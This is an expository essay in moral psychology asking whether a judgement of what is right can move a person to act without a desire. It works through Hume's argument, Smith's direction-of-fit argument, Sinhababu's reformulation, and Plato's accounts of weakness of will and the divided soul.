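# Reason and will in accounts of agency: whether judgement by itself can direct action

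## The question and the terms it needs

Philosophers of action study what people do on purpose, and one of their oldest problems is how thinking about what to do leads to doing it. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, describe deliberation as practical in two senses: it is about action, and it moves people to act. Philosophers disagree about how it moves them. Some hold that a judgement about what is good or right can direct action by itself. Others think it needs help from a desire or a separate act of will. The disagreement runs from Plato to present-day work in moral psychology and decision theory.

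In an everyday example of the problem, a woman finds a wallet at a bus stop. It holds some cash and a card with the owner's name and address. Nobody is watching. She judges that she should return it, walks to the address and hands it over. What moved her to do so? Perhaps the judgement did. Perhaps she wanted something, such as the owner's relief or thanks, and the judgement only identified how to get it. Or perhaps she also had to decide to go, and deciding was a separate step from judging or wanting.

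If a friend asked why she returned the wallet, she would probably say that it was the right thing to do and not mention wanting to, but her answer would not settle whether a desire moved her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) records that some philosophers take answers like hers as evidence that belief can move people without desire. Their opponents reply that people's reports of their own motives are unreliable.

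The same entry describes a regularity that any theory has to explain. People ordinarily have some motivation to do what they judge right, and when the judgement changes, the motivation changes too. If the woman learned on the way that the man on the card had stolen the wallet, she would stop heading for his door and look for a police station. Most beliefs do not motivate in this way. Someone who believes that an antibiotic cures a certain infection may have no motivation to take it unless she also thinks that she has the infection and either wants a cure or judges that she ought to get one.

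The regularity has exceptions. The woman might judge that returning the wallet is best and keep it anyway. This is weakness of will (akrasia in Greek), which means acting freely against one's own judgement of what is best. If she first talks herself into thinking that the owner will not miss the money, this is not weakness of will, because her judgement has changed and she acts in line with the new one. It is also not weakness of will if a compulsion leaves her no choice. An amoralist sincerely judges that she should return the wallet but feels no pull to do so, whereas a weak-willed person may feel a strong pull and still keep the wallet. How far such cases count against the power of judgement to direct action depends on the evidence about them.

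### Belief, desire and direction of fit

A belief is a state that represents how things are, and it is mistaken if they are otherwise. The woman believes the wallet belongs to the man on the card; if it belongs to his brother, she is wrong. Desire is harder to define, because the everyday word suggests a craving but philosophers mostly use it more broadly. According to PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, "desire" in philosophy often means simply a motivational state of mind. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, describes an account of this kind, which identifies desire by how it works with belief to produce action and doesn't require any particular feeling. In this broad sense, a desire is any state that disposes its holder to bring something about. The woman can return the wallet glumly, wishing she were at home, and still have desired to return it.

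The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) works through several versions of the view that desires are dispositions to act. On the simplest version, to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. This implies that a woman who tends to stutter desires to stutter. Defenders therefore add belief to the definition, so that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. The philosopher Dennis Stampe raised a problem for that version too. A nervous tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will make her double fault, and this belief causes her to serve that way, even though she does not want to double fault.

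One remedy is to define a desire as a state whose function is to bring about its object. The tennis player's belief is then not a desire, because its function is not to bring about a double fault. The same idea underlies two technical terms. A cognitive state has the function of representing, and a conative state has the function of moving its holder towards something. Beliefs are cognitive. Desires and intentions are conative, though some philosophers deny that intentions can be reduced to desires.

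Without some such restriction, the broad sense of "desire" makes the claim that action needs desire true by definition. Holton (2009), in *Belief/Desire Psychology & The Humean Theory of Motivation*, a set of lecture notes, points out that if anything that gets a person to act counts as a desire, then of course there is a desire behind every action. If a desire has to be a state with a certain role, a belief that led someone to act would not become a desire merely by doing so, and whether beliefs ever lead people to act unaided is a real question.

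Defining wanting by its function may still leave something out. Holton discusses the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of a man who switches on every radio he can find but gets no pleasure or satisfaction from it. In the broad sense he wants the radios on, yet most people are reluctant to say so. Philosophers who think that wanting something involves seeing some good in it take that reluctance as a hint that they are right.

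The usual illustration of the difference between representing and moving comes from Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If all goes well, the two lists match. Now suppose that both lists say "butter" but the basket holds margarine. The shopper's mistake is in what he did, so he corrects it by exchanging the margarine for butter. It would be absurd for him to change "butter" to "margarine" on his list, but that is the right correction for the detective. The same list can therefore be a plan or a record, and the difference shows only when the list and the basket disagree and one of them has to change.

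Anscombe drew the contrast between practical and speculative thought that is now called "direction of fit", as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy indicates. Beliefs resemble the detective's list because a belief should change when it disagrees with the world. Desires resemble the shopper's list, where a mismatch calls for a change in the world. The woman's desire that the owner have his wallet back is not a mistake while he is still without it, and she satisfies it by walking to his door.

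The literal meaning of this comparison is less clear than the picture suggests. It may be a claim about which side *ought* to give way, or a causal claim that the world tends to produce true beliefs, while desires tend to produce a world that satisfies them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that agreement is unlikely.

The woman's judgement that she should return the wallet is hard to classify because it resembles both lists. It could be wrong, and she would withdraw it on learning more, as the detective would amend his record. But having made it, she also sets off, as the shopper does. Some philosophers conclude that a single state can be both a belief and a desire, known in the literature as a "besire". Such a state need not have both directions of fit towards the same thing, as Holton points out with a different example. It could represent returning the wallet as right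 while moving her towards the owner's having it back. Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, instead used direction of fit to argue that whatever moves a person to act must include a desire distinct from her beliefs.

### Three questions that discussions run together

Whether judgement can direct action by itself is really three questions:

- Can a belief cause action with no desire present?
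- Can reasoning create a desire that did not derive from an earlier one?
- Is judging a thing good already a way of wanting it?

Everyone agrees that reasoning often creates new desires from existing ones. The woman wants to return the wallet, works out that a certain bus passes the house, and so wants to catch that bus. The dispute is over whether her reasoning could also produce the desire to return the wallet without relying on any desire she already had. She may not be able to tell. If she already had a general desire to do what is right, she might want to return the wallet only as an instance of doing right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that, from the inside, such a desire is hard to distinguish from a desire for the thing for its own sake.

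These questions can have different answers, as variations on the wallet story show. Suppose that the woman thinks the matter over and forms a desire to return the wallet that serves no earlier desire, and she sets off because of it. Reasoning has created a new desire, but no belief has caused action without desire, since she already had the desire when she set off. PhilPapers describes rationalists who hold a view of this kind. In its example, the belief that giving $200 to Oxfam is a moral obligation produces a desire to give. The woman's judgement is also not a kind of wanting, because it came first and produced the desire as a separate state.

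In a different story, the judgement leads her straight to the door without any desire, so belief alone causes the action. Someone could accept this and still think that desires come only from earlier desires, habit or upbringing, and never from reasoning. They could also deny that the judgement was a way of wanting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists John McDowell among the philosophers who hold that a judgement of goodness can lead to action and yet is very different from a desire.

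Alternatively, judging the return good may be the same as wanting it. In that case she had a desire from the moment she judged, and her walk to the door is not an example of action without desire. Nor does it follow that reasoning can create a desire from nothing. If she reached her judgement from others she already held, such as that honesty is good or that a stranger's trouble matters, then on this view those earlier judgements were also desires, and the new desire derived from them.

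People who say that judging is wanting may mean very different things. Noncognitivists hold that a moral judgement expresses a desire or some other conative state and is not a belief. They can therefore agree that the woman's judgement moved her while insisting that only conative states move anyone. Defenders of desire-as-belief hold that to desire something is to believe it good, or to believe that one has reason to pursue it. *Desire* tentatively traces this idea to Socrates, and *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?* defends a recent version against objections from hunger and from weakness of will. The disagreement reflects what Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires*, identify as the two dominant conceptions of desire, as a state that motivates and as a positive evaluation. An evaluative judgement here is any judgement that something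 is good, right, or what one has reason to do. The term leaves open whether such a judgement is purely cognitive.

The claim that whoever judges a thing good wants it is also easily confused with its converse, that whoever wants a thing judges it good. Rats want to get away from cats, but it is doubtful that rats represent anything as good. This is a difficulty for the view that desires just are judgements of goodness, but not for the claim that a person who judges something good thereby wants it.

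### Motivating and normative reasons

Someone explaining why the woman returned the wallet might say what made it a good thing to do or what got her to do it. The first is a normative reason, which counts in favour of an act, and the second is a motivating reason, which is what in fact moved someone to act. The owner's need for his card is a normative reason to return the wallet, and if she returns it because he needs it, his need is also her motivating reason. If she returns it in hope of a reward, his need still counts in favour of returning it but is not why she does. She may even care about his need and hope for the reward, but act on only one of the two. Davidson used cases like this last one to argue that motivating reasons are causes, because someone who has a reason and acts does not act for that reason unless it brought the action about.

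Mistakes complicate this, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates with *Othello*. Othello kills Desdemona because he thinks she has been unfaithful. She has not, so he lacks even the fact that he thinks justifies him. Her supposed infidelity motivates him, but the fact that he *believes* in it explains the killing. The entry therefore distinguishes explanatory reasons from reasons that justify and reasons that motivate.

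For much of the twentieth century, philosophers took motivating reasons to be mental states. In Davidson's 1963 account, a person's reason consisted of a "pro attitude", roughly a desire, and a belief about how to satisfy it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now counts the mental-state view as a minority position, partly because people who deliberate think about the wallet and its owner and hardly ever about their own beliefs. This matters less to the dispute over judgement and desire than it may appear. Even if her reason was the fact that the wallet is his, the same fact does not move other people, so one can still ask what state in her enabled it to move her.

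The distinction also separates two claims about desire. One is that a person has a normative reason to do something only if doing it serves some desire of hers. The other is that nothing moves her to act without a desire. Holton treats them as largely independent. For example, one could think that the woman has reason to return the wallet whatever she wants, and also that she will stay on the bench unless she wants something.

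### Five answers

Philosophers have given five main answers to the question of what moved her. The Humean theory of motivation, named after the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, is the view that a belief can move someone to act only together with a desire that the belief did not produce by itself. Plato, the Stoics and Plotinus held that reason by itself inclines a person towards what it grasps as good. In Aristotle's account, intellect and desire move a person together, and one kind of desire, which he calls wish, belongs to reason. Voluntarists hold that the will is a power distinct from judgement, so the woman could see what she should do and still have to choose whether to do it. Modern anti-Humeans hold that a belief about what she should do can move her directly or produce the desire that does.

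## The Humean view that belief never moves us without desire

Before David Hume, moralists commonly described reason and passion as competing for control of a person, and they called people virtuous to the extent that reason won. In the eighteenth century, "passion" meant any emotion or desire. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argued that reason and passion do not compete, because reason alone never moves anyone to act and so can never oppose a passion. He gave one argument about what reasoning discovers and another about what passions are.

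### What reasoning finds out

Hume divides reasoning into two kinds. We use demonstrative reasoning, as in mathematics, to work out how ideas relate, and probable reasoning to learn from experience what causes what. He doubts that anyone will claim that demonstration alone moves people. A merchant adds up what he owes because he wants to know what sum will pay off the debt, and the arithmetic affects what he does only by informing him about the effects of paying that sum.

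Reasoning about causes affects what people do. On Hume's account, the prospect of pleasure or pain makes a person want something or want to avoid it. The person then works out by reasoning what would bring that outcome about and comes to want that too, so when the reasoning changes, the action changes. But someone who cared about neither the cause nor the effect would not care that one produces the other, so Hume concludes that reason directs impulses but never supplies them. For example, if the woman with the wallet learns that a certain bus stops near the owner's house, she will board it only if she wants to get there.

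Hume argues that reason therefore cannot resist a passion either. Only an opposing impulse could hold a passion back. If reason could supply that impulse, it could also produce an action by itself when no passion opposed it, which Hume has just ruled out. So if the woman feels tempted to keep the cash and returns it anyway, some other passion must have overcome the temptation. Hume makes his best-known remark in this context, that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

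Not being indifferent to something is different from already desiring it. Pigden, in *If Not Non-Cognitivism, Then What?*, illustrates this with a man watching television who has no desire for beer until he hears that there is some in the fridge. The news triggers what Pigden calls a disposition to acquire desires, rather than showing the man how to get something he already wanted. A taste for chocolate is another such disposition. Pigden denies that these dispositions are themselves desires, because they have no particular state of affairs as their object. Someone who likes chocolate does not thereby want to eat a certain amount of it each day.

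Pigden also gives examples against Hume's treatment of mathematics. Thomas Hobbes came across a proof of Pythagoras' theorem at forty and fell in love with geometry, and Bertrand Russell had much the same experience when he began Euclid at eleven. Both acquired new ambitions, such as Hobbes's ambition to square the circle, that were not means to anything they had wanted before.

These cases do not show belief acting alone. Pigden agrees that few people react to Euclid as Hobbes and Russell did, so something besides their beliefs must have made the difference. A Humean can call this a desire in a broad sense, or accept Pigden's suggestion and amend the theory so that a new desire requires either an earlier desire or a disposition to acquire the new one. But the woman might be disposed to want to do whatever she judges she ought to do. That disposition would satisfy the amended theory, and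 a rationalist could accept it as a description of how reason moves her.

### What a passion is

Hume's other argument starts from the nature of truth. An idea is true or false because it represents something, and it contradicts reason when it disagrees with what it represents. Hume says that being angry, like being thirsty or more than five feet tall, represents nothing, so it cannot be false. The same holds for any passion, so a passion cannot contradict reason.

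Hume allows that a passion can be called unreasonable in two loose senses. A man may fear something that does not exist, or he may choose means that will not achieve his end. In both cases the mistake lies in his judgement, and the passion gives way when he discovers it. Someone who learns that the fruit he longs for tastes bad will stop longing for it. A preference that rests on no false judgement is not contrary to reason. Hume applies this even to a man who would rather see the world destroyed than scratch his finger, and to one who prefers a good he admits is smaller. A small good can produce a stronger desire than a great one, as a pound weight in the right position can lift a hundred, so Hume does not need to find a fault of reasoning in weakness of will.

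The comparison with height is hard to accept. People are usually angry at someone, and the woman's desire is about the owner and his wallet. Pigden, following Smith, takes a desire to involve a representation of the desired state of affairs. Humeans who agree need a different contrast between belief and desire. They can say that a desire represents its object but is not mistaken when the object is missing, which is the idea behind direction of fit.

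### Calm passions

Hume holds that reason never opposes passion, though it often seems to because people mistake calm passions for reason. Calm passions, like reasoning, produce very little feeling, and people know of them mainly from their effects. Hume's examples include benevolence, love of life, kindness to children and a general appetite for what is good. Violent passions include the fear that a sudden threat produces, and the resentment that makes an injured man want the culprit to suffer whether or not he gains by it. Hume describes what people call strength of mind as the habit of acting on calm passions when violent ones conflict with them.

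This gives Hume a way to explain the woman who coolly returns the wallet while the cash tempts her. It also makes his view hard to test, because whenever someone seems to act on judgement alone, a Humean can suppose that there was a calm passion too faint to notice.

Thomas Reid, a contemporary of Hume, raised a further difficulty about the general appetite for good, and Pigden revives it. People cannot want a long and flourishing life until they think of themselves as lasting through time and able to fare well or badly. Babies lack these beliefs, so they cannot have the desire. Once people form the beliefs, the desire follows, and most do not want their long-term good as a means to something else. If this is right, one of the calm passions Hume most needs comes from belief without the help of an earlier desire.

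A Humean might answer that a desire can depend on a belief without being the conclusion of any reasoning. Reid himself attributed the desire for one's own good to the human constitution, and perhaps people are built to have this desire once they can conceive of their own good. A Humean who gives this answer can still hold that reasoning never produces new desires except as means to old ones, but gives up the broader claim that beliefs never do.

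### Whether Hume was a Humean

Hume applies his conclusion about reason to morality in Book 3 of the *Treatise* (Hume Texts Online). He begins by observing that morality influences what people feel and do. A sense of duty governs them, and the thought that an act is unjust often deters them. Because he holds that reason alone has no such influence, he infers that morality does not derive from reason.

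Many philosophers have read Hume as arguing for noncognitivism. Moral judgements move people by themselves and beliefs do not, so moral judgements are not beliefs. But this inference works only if what Hume calls "reason" is the source of every belief, and Pigden denies that it is. He argues that by "reason" Hume mostly means a power of inference. A man who bites into mussels on toast comes to believe that they are delicious without inferring it. Hume also compares virtue and vice to colours and sounds, and "this rose is red" can be true even if redness depends on how people see. On Pigden's reading, Hume concludes that moral beliefs rest on feeling, and strictly speaking the feeling moves people. The taste of the mussels prompts another bite, and the approval someone feels for a generous act prompts her to imitate it.

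Sandis (2009), in *Hume and the Debate on 'Motivating Reasons'*, reads Hume as accepting that some beliefs move people by themselves. He cites a passage where Hume says that beliefs influence the passions as sense impressions do, but less strongly. In Sandis's reconstruction, Hume holds that moral beliefs produce action by themselves, while beliefs reached by reason alone do not. It follows that people do not reach moral beliefs by reason alone. This reading would place Hume closer to the anti-Humeans than to the Humeans.

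The argument about causes and effects fits badly with these readings. Pigden concedes that it looks general, and that anyone it persuades is thinking about beliefs as such, not about where they came from. A merchant who no longer cared about his debts would be no more likely to pay one after seeing the total written down than after working it out.

The moral argument has other weaknesses on any reading. Pigden points out that warnings on cigarette packets affect smokers only because smokers want to live. Moral teaching may work in the same way, since parents teach children to want to do right as well as which things are right. Pigden also objects that Hume lists the kinds of truth that reason discovers and leaves out moral truths, which assumes what the argument was supposed to prove. Sandis adds that in Hume's own account of causation, anything may produce anything, and only experience can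 show what does. By that standard, Hume would need evidence from experience to rule out that some beliefs produce action by themselves.

### Smith's argument from direction of fit

Twentieth-century Humeans mostly relied on analysis of what it is to act for a reason. They started from Donald Davidson's model, in which a reason consists of a pro attitude and a belief. The woman has a pro attitude towards the owner having his wallet, and she believes that walking to his address will achieve this. Together, the attitude and the belief explain what she wanted and why she walked there. Because her reason includes the desire, a Humean can say both that she acted for a reason and that a desire moved her.

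Davidson's pro attitudes, however, include regarding an act as obligatory. The philosopher John Searle complained that this blurs the difference between what people want to do and what they have to do whether they want to or not. It also makes the model too broad for a Humean's purposes, since someone who thinks that judgements of obligation are beliefs could accept the model.

Smith, in his 1987 article, argued that a motivating reason must include a desire. The argument runs:

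1. To have a motivating reason is, among other things, to have a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world must fit.
3. Only desires are states that the world must fit.
4. So to have a motivating reason is, among other things, to have a desire.

Smith defines "fit" functionally, by what the states tend to do. When a person perceives that something is not the case, a belief that it is the case tends to disappear, while a desire that it be the case tends to endure and disposes the person to bring it about. If the woman believes the wallet is in her bag and then finds the bag empty, she stops believing it. If she wants the wallet to be with its owner and sees that it is not, she goes on wanting this and sets off to return it. The definition does not mention feelings, so it easily covers calm passions.

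It also supports the premise that only desires are states that the world must fit. A state that was both a belief and a desire for the same thing would have to vanish and endure in response to the same perception, which Smith calls incoherent. He is less worried by hopes and wishes, which also seem to be states that the world must fit. According to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, he responds by restating the theory in terms of pro-attitudes, which include hopes and wishes.

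In *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, Law (2007) offers cases that do not match the definition. Someone high up on a solid platform may go on believing she will fall. People with delusions keep their beliefs despite contrary evidence. Some desires disappear when they go unsatisfied. Law cites the economist Amartya Sen's finding that Indian women rated their health better than men rated theirs, although it was no better. Sen suggests the women knew they had less access to health care and had adapted their preferences to it.

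Smith can reply that a tendency need not always show itself. Sugar tends to dissolve in water even though it won't dissolve in water already saturated with sugar. Law thinks this reply fails for ordinary visual illusions. A teacher draws two equal lines on a board, measures them, and adds arrowheads that make one look longer. He still believes they are equal, and nothing suggests his belief even tended to give way. A Humean could repair the definition by replacing "perception" with "evidence on balance", since the teacher has good evidence that his eyes are deceiving him, but would still need the reply about sugar to deal with the delusions.

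The alternative is to say that beliefs *ought* to give way to contrary evidence and desires need not. Smith avoids this because he wants to use direction of fit to explain what normative judgements are, and an "ought" in the definition would make the explanation circular. Gregory (2012), in *Changing direction on direction of fit*, nevertheless defends a normative account. Law objects that the normative version no longer keeps beliefs and desires apart. If someone offers a fortune to anyone who believes that pixies are marching along the wall, a person who manages to believe it has evidence against her belief and a financial reason to keep it. She ought to drop it in one sense and keep it in another, with no contradiction. Law infers that a single state could be subject to the norms for both beliefs and desires, and so could have both directions of fit.

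The pixie example does not show a belief functioning as a desire. The rich believer has a reason to keep her belief, but the belief does not make her look for pixies to put on the wall. Still, Smith needs to show that no single state can function as both a belief and a desire, and the difference in norms does not show this.

Smith's argument also depends on "fit" having the same meaning in every premise. If "fit" refers to what a state tends to do, the link with goals is easy to accept, because someone with a goal tends to pursue it. But then it is an open question whether beliefs can also have such tendencies. The woman's belief that she ought to return the wallet might disappear if she learned that the man on the card had stolen it, and until then it might dispose her to return it. The belief would not have to disappear and persist at the same time, because the fact that would end it, that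 the man stole the wallet, is different from the fact it disposes her to change, that she still has the wallet. If "fit" refers to what a state ought to do, the difference between beliefs and desires is clearer, but it no longer follows that only desires motivate people.

Arruda (2019), in *What the Humean Theory of Motivation Gets Wrong*, rejects the assumption, common among Humeans, that desires can motivate because they have some special and essential feature, such as their direction of fit, and that beliefs cannot motivate because they lack it. Arruda argues that this assumption faces apparent counterexamples. If desires do not get their power to motivate from such a feature, showing that beliefs lack it does not show that beliefs cannot motivate.

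Even a sound version of Smith's argument would leave much of the dispute open. In *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation*, published in the same volume of *Mind*, Pettit (1987) replied that Smith had neither brought out the central issue nor settled it in the Humeans' favour. For example, the argument does not settle where desires come from. Pigden describes a case in which the belief that an act will save someone from ruin is enough to create a desire to do it, and that desire then combines with a further belief to produce action. Every action would still involve a desire, as Smith says, but belief would be the "grandmother" of the action, and reason would have the influence that Hume denied it.

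### Sinhababu's version

In *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, Sinhababu (2009) formulates the Humean theory as two claims. The first, the Desire-Belief Theory of Action, is that desire is necessary for action, and that no other mental state is necessary except a means-end belief. The second, "Desire Out? Desire In!", is that reasoning can change a desire only if the reasoning has another desire among its premises. Sinhababu says that without the second claim, reason would be the master of passion.

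Smith described a conflict between the Humean theory and two popular claims about moral judgements, that they are beliefs and that they motivate by themselves. He tried to keep both claims by adopting a weaker Humean theory, which does not restrict how reasoning can produce desires. If Sinhababu is right to add such a restriction, at least one of the claims is false of human beings.

To avoid making the theory true by definition, Sinhababu describes desire by several effects that one can look for separately:

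- **Motivation.** Someone who wants an outcome and believes that an act would bring it about has some motivation to do the act. The motivation grows with the strength of the desire and with how likely she thinks the act is to succeed.
- **Pleasure and displeasure.** It pleases her when the outcome becomes more likely or when she vividly imagines it, and it displeases her when the outcome becomes less likely.
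- **Attention.** She tends to notice things that she associates with the outcome. A hungry person who walks into a kitchen notices the coconut cream pie and not the grain of the table.
- **Vividness.** Vivid images of the outcome make the desire stronger, and they increase the feelings it produces even more.

He also divides desires into positive desires and aversions, which differ in how success and failure feel. People feel delight or disappointment over a good meal, but relief or anxiety over catching a flight.

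The point about vividness comes from Hume, who illustrated it with a story about Athens. Themistocles had a secret plan to burn the ships of the other Greek states while they lay in a nearby port. The Athenians let only Aristides hear it, and when he reported that it was advantageous but unjust, they voted against it unanimously. Hume thought that "advantage" was too general an idea to excite anyone, so the vote did not show a passionate love of justice. He thought the Athenians might have chosen differently if they could have pictured the burning ships.

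Sinhababu uses these features to explain the feeling of obligation, which his opponents regard as unlike any desire. A teacher has promised to return his students' papers the next day. As he starts grading, friends invite him to a party. He keeps grading and says he is doing what he has to do, not what he wants to. A Humean who only credits him with a strong desire to keep promises can explain why he stays, but not why staying feels like an obligation.

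In one version of the story, the teacher seriously considers going to the party, which seems exciting and which he would be disappointed to miss. He expects only a dull satisfaction from handing back the papers, but the thought of facing his students without them makes him anxious. Sinhababu takes the anxiety as a sign that an aversion to breaking his obligations keeps the teacher at his desk. An opponent could say that the teacher's belief that he ought to keep his promise both moves him and makes him anxious. Sinhababu replies that both sides need aversions anyway to explain other actions. A man who moves his chair because bees surround him also feels anxious, and no moral belief explains his anxiety. The Humean therefore explains the teacher's action with a state that both sides accept, while the opponent adds a new source of motivation.

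In another version, the teacher never weighs the options. He is sorry to miss the party, but grading seems simply necessary, and he acts on the less intense feeling. Sinhababu says that obligation is an abstract idea that brings few images to mind, and that a reliable person doesn't picture himself failing. He compares the teacher to someone who refuses to jump out of a fourth-storey window to earn $100 for his family. That person's desire to go on living leads him to refuse calmly, because he never imagines the fall. If a billionaire offered $100 million to Doctors Without Borders for the same jump, he would have to think about it, and his fear would become intense. People can also feel constrained without being obligated. A traveller with an expensive ticket for Thursday feels unable to go to a party on Friday, though he owes nobody the trip.

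These explanations support the claim about reasoning less well than they support the claim that desire is present when people act from obligation. The teacher's anxiety is evidence of an aversion, but not of where the aversion came from. He would feel just as anxious if it came from his judgement that he ought to keep his promise. Sinhababu answers that his theory is simpler. That is a real advantage over a theory that gives beliefs a motivating power of their own, but a theory that accepts all his desires and lets a few beliefs create new ones adds only one causal route, and such a small difference in simplicity is weak evidence about how human minds work.

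Sinhababu treats the Humean theory as a contingent truth about human psychology, whereas some other Humeans think that the concept of action requires desire. He thinks that agents whose beliefs move them without desire may be possible, so imagined examples of such agents are no objection to his view. The theory still matters for ethics because the claims it conflicts with are supposed to hold of actual people. In *Précis of Humean Nature*, Sinhababu (2018) therefore bases his case on how well desire explains what people do, think and feel. Law called the Humean view "pretty standard" in 2007, but according to a review of Sinhababu's later book, *Humean Nature*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, it has long since lost that status.

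Treating the theory as empirical also makes calm passions easier to test. Sinhababu accepts that we would have reason to reject the theory if people didn't have the experiences it predicts. A teacher who grades out of a calm aversion should become anxious when he pictures his students' disappointed faces. If he always graded on time but felt nothing when he pictured them, and no relief when he finished, a Humean would struggle to say what desire had moved him to grade.

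## Plato, the Stoics and Plotinus on reason that wants the good

A Humean explains the actions of conscientious people, such as the teacher who stays home to grade, by a desire or aversion. Plato and his successors also accepted explanations by desire, but they thought the desire could belong to reason itself. In the earliest version of the idea, Plato has his teacher Socrates claim only that people who know what is good always act on that knowledge, without explaining why it moves them.

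### Being overcome by pleasure

In Plato's *Protagoras* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1924), Socrates asks the travelling teacher Protagoras what he thinks of knowledge. Socrates says most people believe that a man can know what is best and still be ruled by anger, pleasure, pain, love or fear, which drags his knowledge about like a slave (352b–c; these references give the page of a Renaissance edition and are printed in the margins of modern ones). Both men reject this opinion and imagine arguing with the majority who hold it.

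Socrates begins by asking what is wrong with the pleasures that overcome people. The majority would say that food, drink and sex are bad when they lead to disease and poverty, which are painful and rule out other pleasures, not because of the enjoyment they give at the time. People also call military service and surgery good, although both hurt, because they lead to health, safe cities and wealth. Socrates thinks the majority can name no end for judging these things except pleasure and relief from pain. For them, "good" therefore amounts to "pleasant" and "bad" to "painful". At 355a he invites them to take this back if they can.

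If they cannot, Socrates may replace "pleasure" with "good". The majority said that a man does what he knows to be bad because pleasure overcomes him, and their claim now becomes that he does it because *good* overcomes him. Socrates imagines a rude questioner who laughs at this and asks whether the good was worth the bad. It was not, since otherwise the man would have made no mistake. But goods can fail to be worth the bads only by being smaller or fewer. Being overcome by pleasure therefore means accepting a greater evil for the sake of a lesser good, and it is hard to see why anyone would do that knowingly.

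The majority might answer that a pleasure now is very different from a pleasure or pain later. Socrates replies that they differ only in how much pleasure or pain they contain, and that someone practised at weighing puts near and distant ones on the scales together. People go wrong because things look larger when near. If our welfare depended on choosing large objects, we would need an art of measurement to stop appearances from misleading us. Socrates argues that we need a similar art for pleasures. Plato has him conclude at 357e that what the majority call being overcome by pleasure is "ignorance in the highest degree".

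On this account, if the woman with the wallet kept it, she did not act against her judgement. The cash in her hand looked larger than the weeks of unease to come, so she briefly judged that keeping it was better, and she changed her mind when she got home.

Socrates then extends the claim from knowledge to belief. At 358b–d he says that nobody who knows or *thinks* that a better course is available takes the worse one, because it is not in human nature to pursue what one believes to be bad. He applies this to courage. Fear is the expectation of something bad, so a coward who refuses to go to war is mistaken about what is dreadful. Knowledge still has an advantage over belief, since a person may lose a mere belief as a pleasure gets closer.

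Exchanging the words "pleasant" and "good" is not enough to prove Socrates' conclusion. Someone who thinks that only pleasure is good can say without contradiction that he took the smaller pleasure. This sounds absurd only if people always want things in proportion to how good they think they are, which Hume denied. Socrates does not argue for this assumption, though everyone present accepts it.

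The comparison with eyesight also causes trouble, because Law's teacher still sees one line as longer after measuring both. Similarly, if the cash still looks large after the woman has weighed it correctly, the appearance might still move her. Plato himself uses the persistence of illusions in Book X of the *Republic* (602c–603a) to argue that the part of the soul that trusts measurement must be different from the part that goes along with the illusion.

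Even if Socrates is right, his account is compatible with much of Hume's. The majority agree that they pursue pleasure as a good thing, so they already have a general desire that knowledge can serve. The art of measurement might move them only in the way that arithmetic moves a merchant who wants to pay his debts.

### A soul with parts

Plato's *Republic* gives a different account of inner conflict. Book IV starts from the principle that one thing cannot do or undergo opposites at the same time, in the same respect and in relation to the same thing. A spinning top can be still and moving at once because its axis stays still while its circumference turns. An archer can push and pull a bow at once because he uses a different hand for each. A person who wants and rejects the same thing at once must also have more than one part.

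Some thirsty people refuse to drink. Something in them urges them to drink and something else forbids it. Socrates says at 439c–d that the prohibition, when there is one, comes from reasoning, while the urge comes from bodily conditions. He concludes that the part of the soul that reasons is distinct from the appetitive part, which hungers, thirsts and lusts.

Before dividing the soul, Socrates answers an objection that would have suited the Socrates of the *Protagoras*. Someone might say (438a) that everyone wants good things, so thirst must be a desire for *good* drink. Socrates replies by comparing thirst with other things that exist in relation to something. The greater is greater than the less, and the *much* greater is greater than the *much* less. Knowledge is of what can be known, while medicine, a particular kind of knowledge, is of health and disease. Likewise, mere thirst is for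 mere drink, and something must be added to it before it is a thirst for a cold drink or a large one. A person can therefore be thirsty without judging that drinking would be good. If thirst included that judgement, she might refuse to drink because she had compared two goods, and Socrates would have no reason to divide her soul.

Plato adds a third part of the soul, spirit, which is the source of anger and the love of honour. In his story, Leontius was walking up to Athens from its port when he noticed corpses lying near the executioner. He wanted to look but was disgusted with himself, and he covered his face until the desire overpowered him. Then he ran up to the corpses with his eyes wide open and told his eyes to take their fill of the fine spectacle. Plato takes the story to show that anger can fight against appetite, and adds that anger normally sides with reason.

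Leontius seems to do what Socrates called impossible in the *Protagoras*. Some scholars think he changes his mind just before he runs, so that he never acts against his judgement. But he is still cursing his eyes when he reaches the bodies, and Plato immediately compares him to people who are angry with themselves because their desires force them to act against their reasoning. The more natural reading is that the *Republic* accepts that weakness of will is possible.

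These conflicts show that people have more than one source of motivation, but they don't show that reason is one of them. Hume could say that someone who refuses to drink also wants to stay healthy, and that she used reason only to learn that the water was dirty. The principle of opposites may also divide the soul into more parts than Plato wants. A thirsty person in a warm bed wants both to get up and to stay there, and both desires seem to be appetites. Plato would have to say that they concern different objects, the water and the warmth, or divide appetite too.

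### What reason loves

In Book IX, at 580d–581b, Plato says that each part of the soul has its own pleasures and desires. Appetite wants food, drink and sex, and also money, because money buys them. Spirit wants victory and a good reputation. The part with which we learn is always straining towards the truth and cares least of the three about wealth or reputation, so Socrates calls it a lover of learning and wisdom. Different parts rule in different people, which produces three types: the lover of gain, the lover of honour and the philosopher.

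Plato differs from Hume in giving reason a desire of its own, rather than treating it as a power that only discovers facts and needs a separate passion to produce action. He identifies the reasoning part of the soul partly by what it loves, as he identifies appetite by what it hungers for. But he does not say that belief alone moves people. When a philosopher gives up a banquet to finish a proof, a desire moves her, and it belongs to the same part of her that follows the proof.

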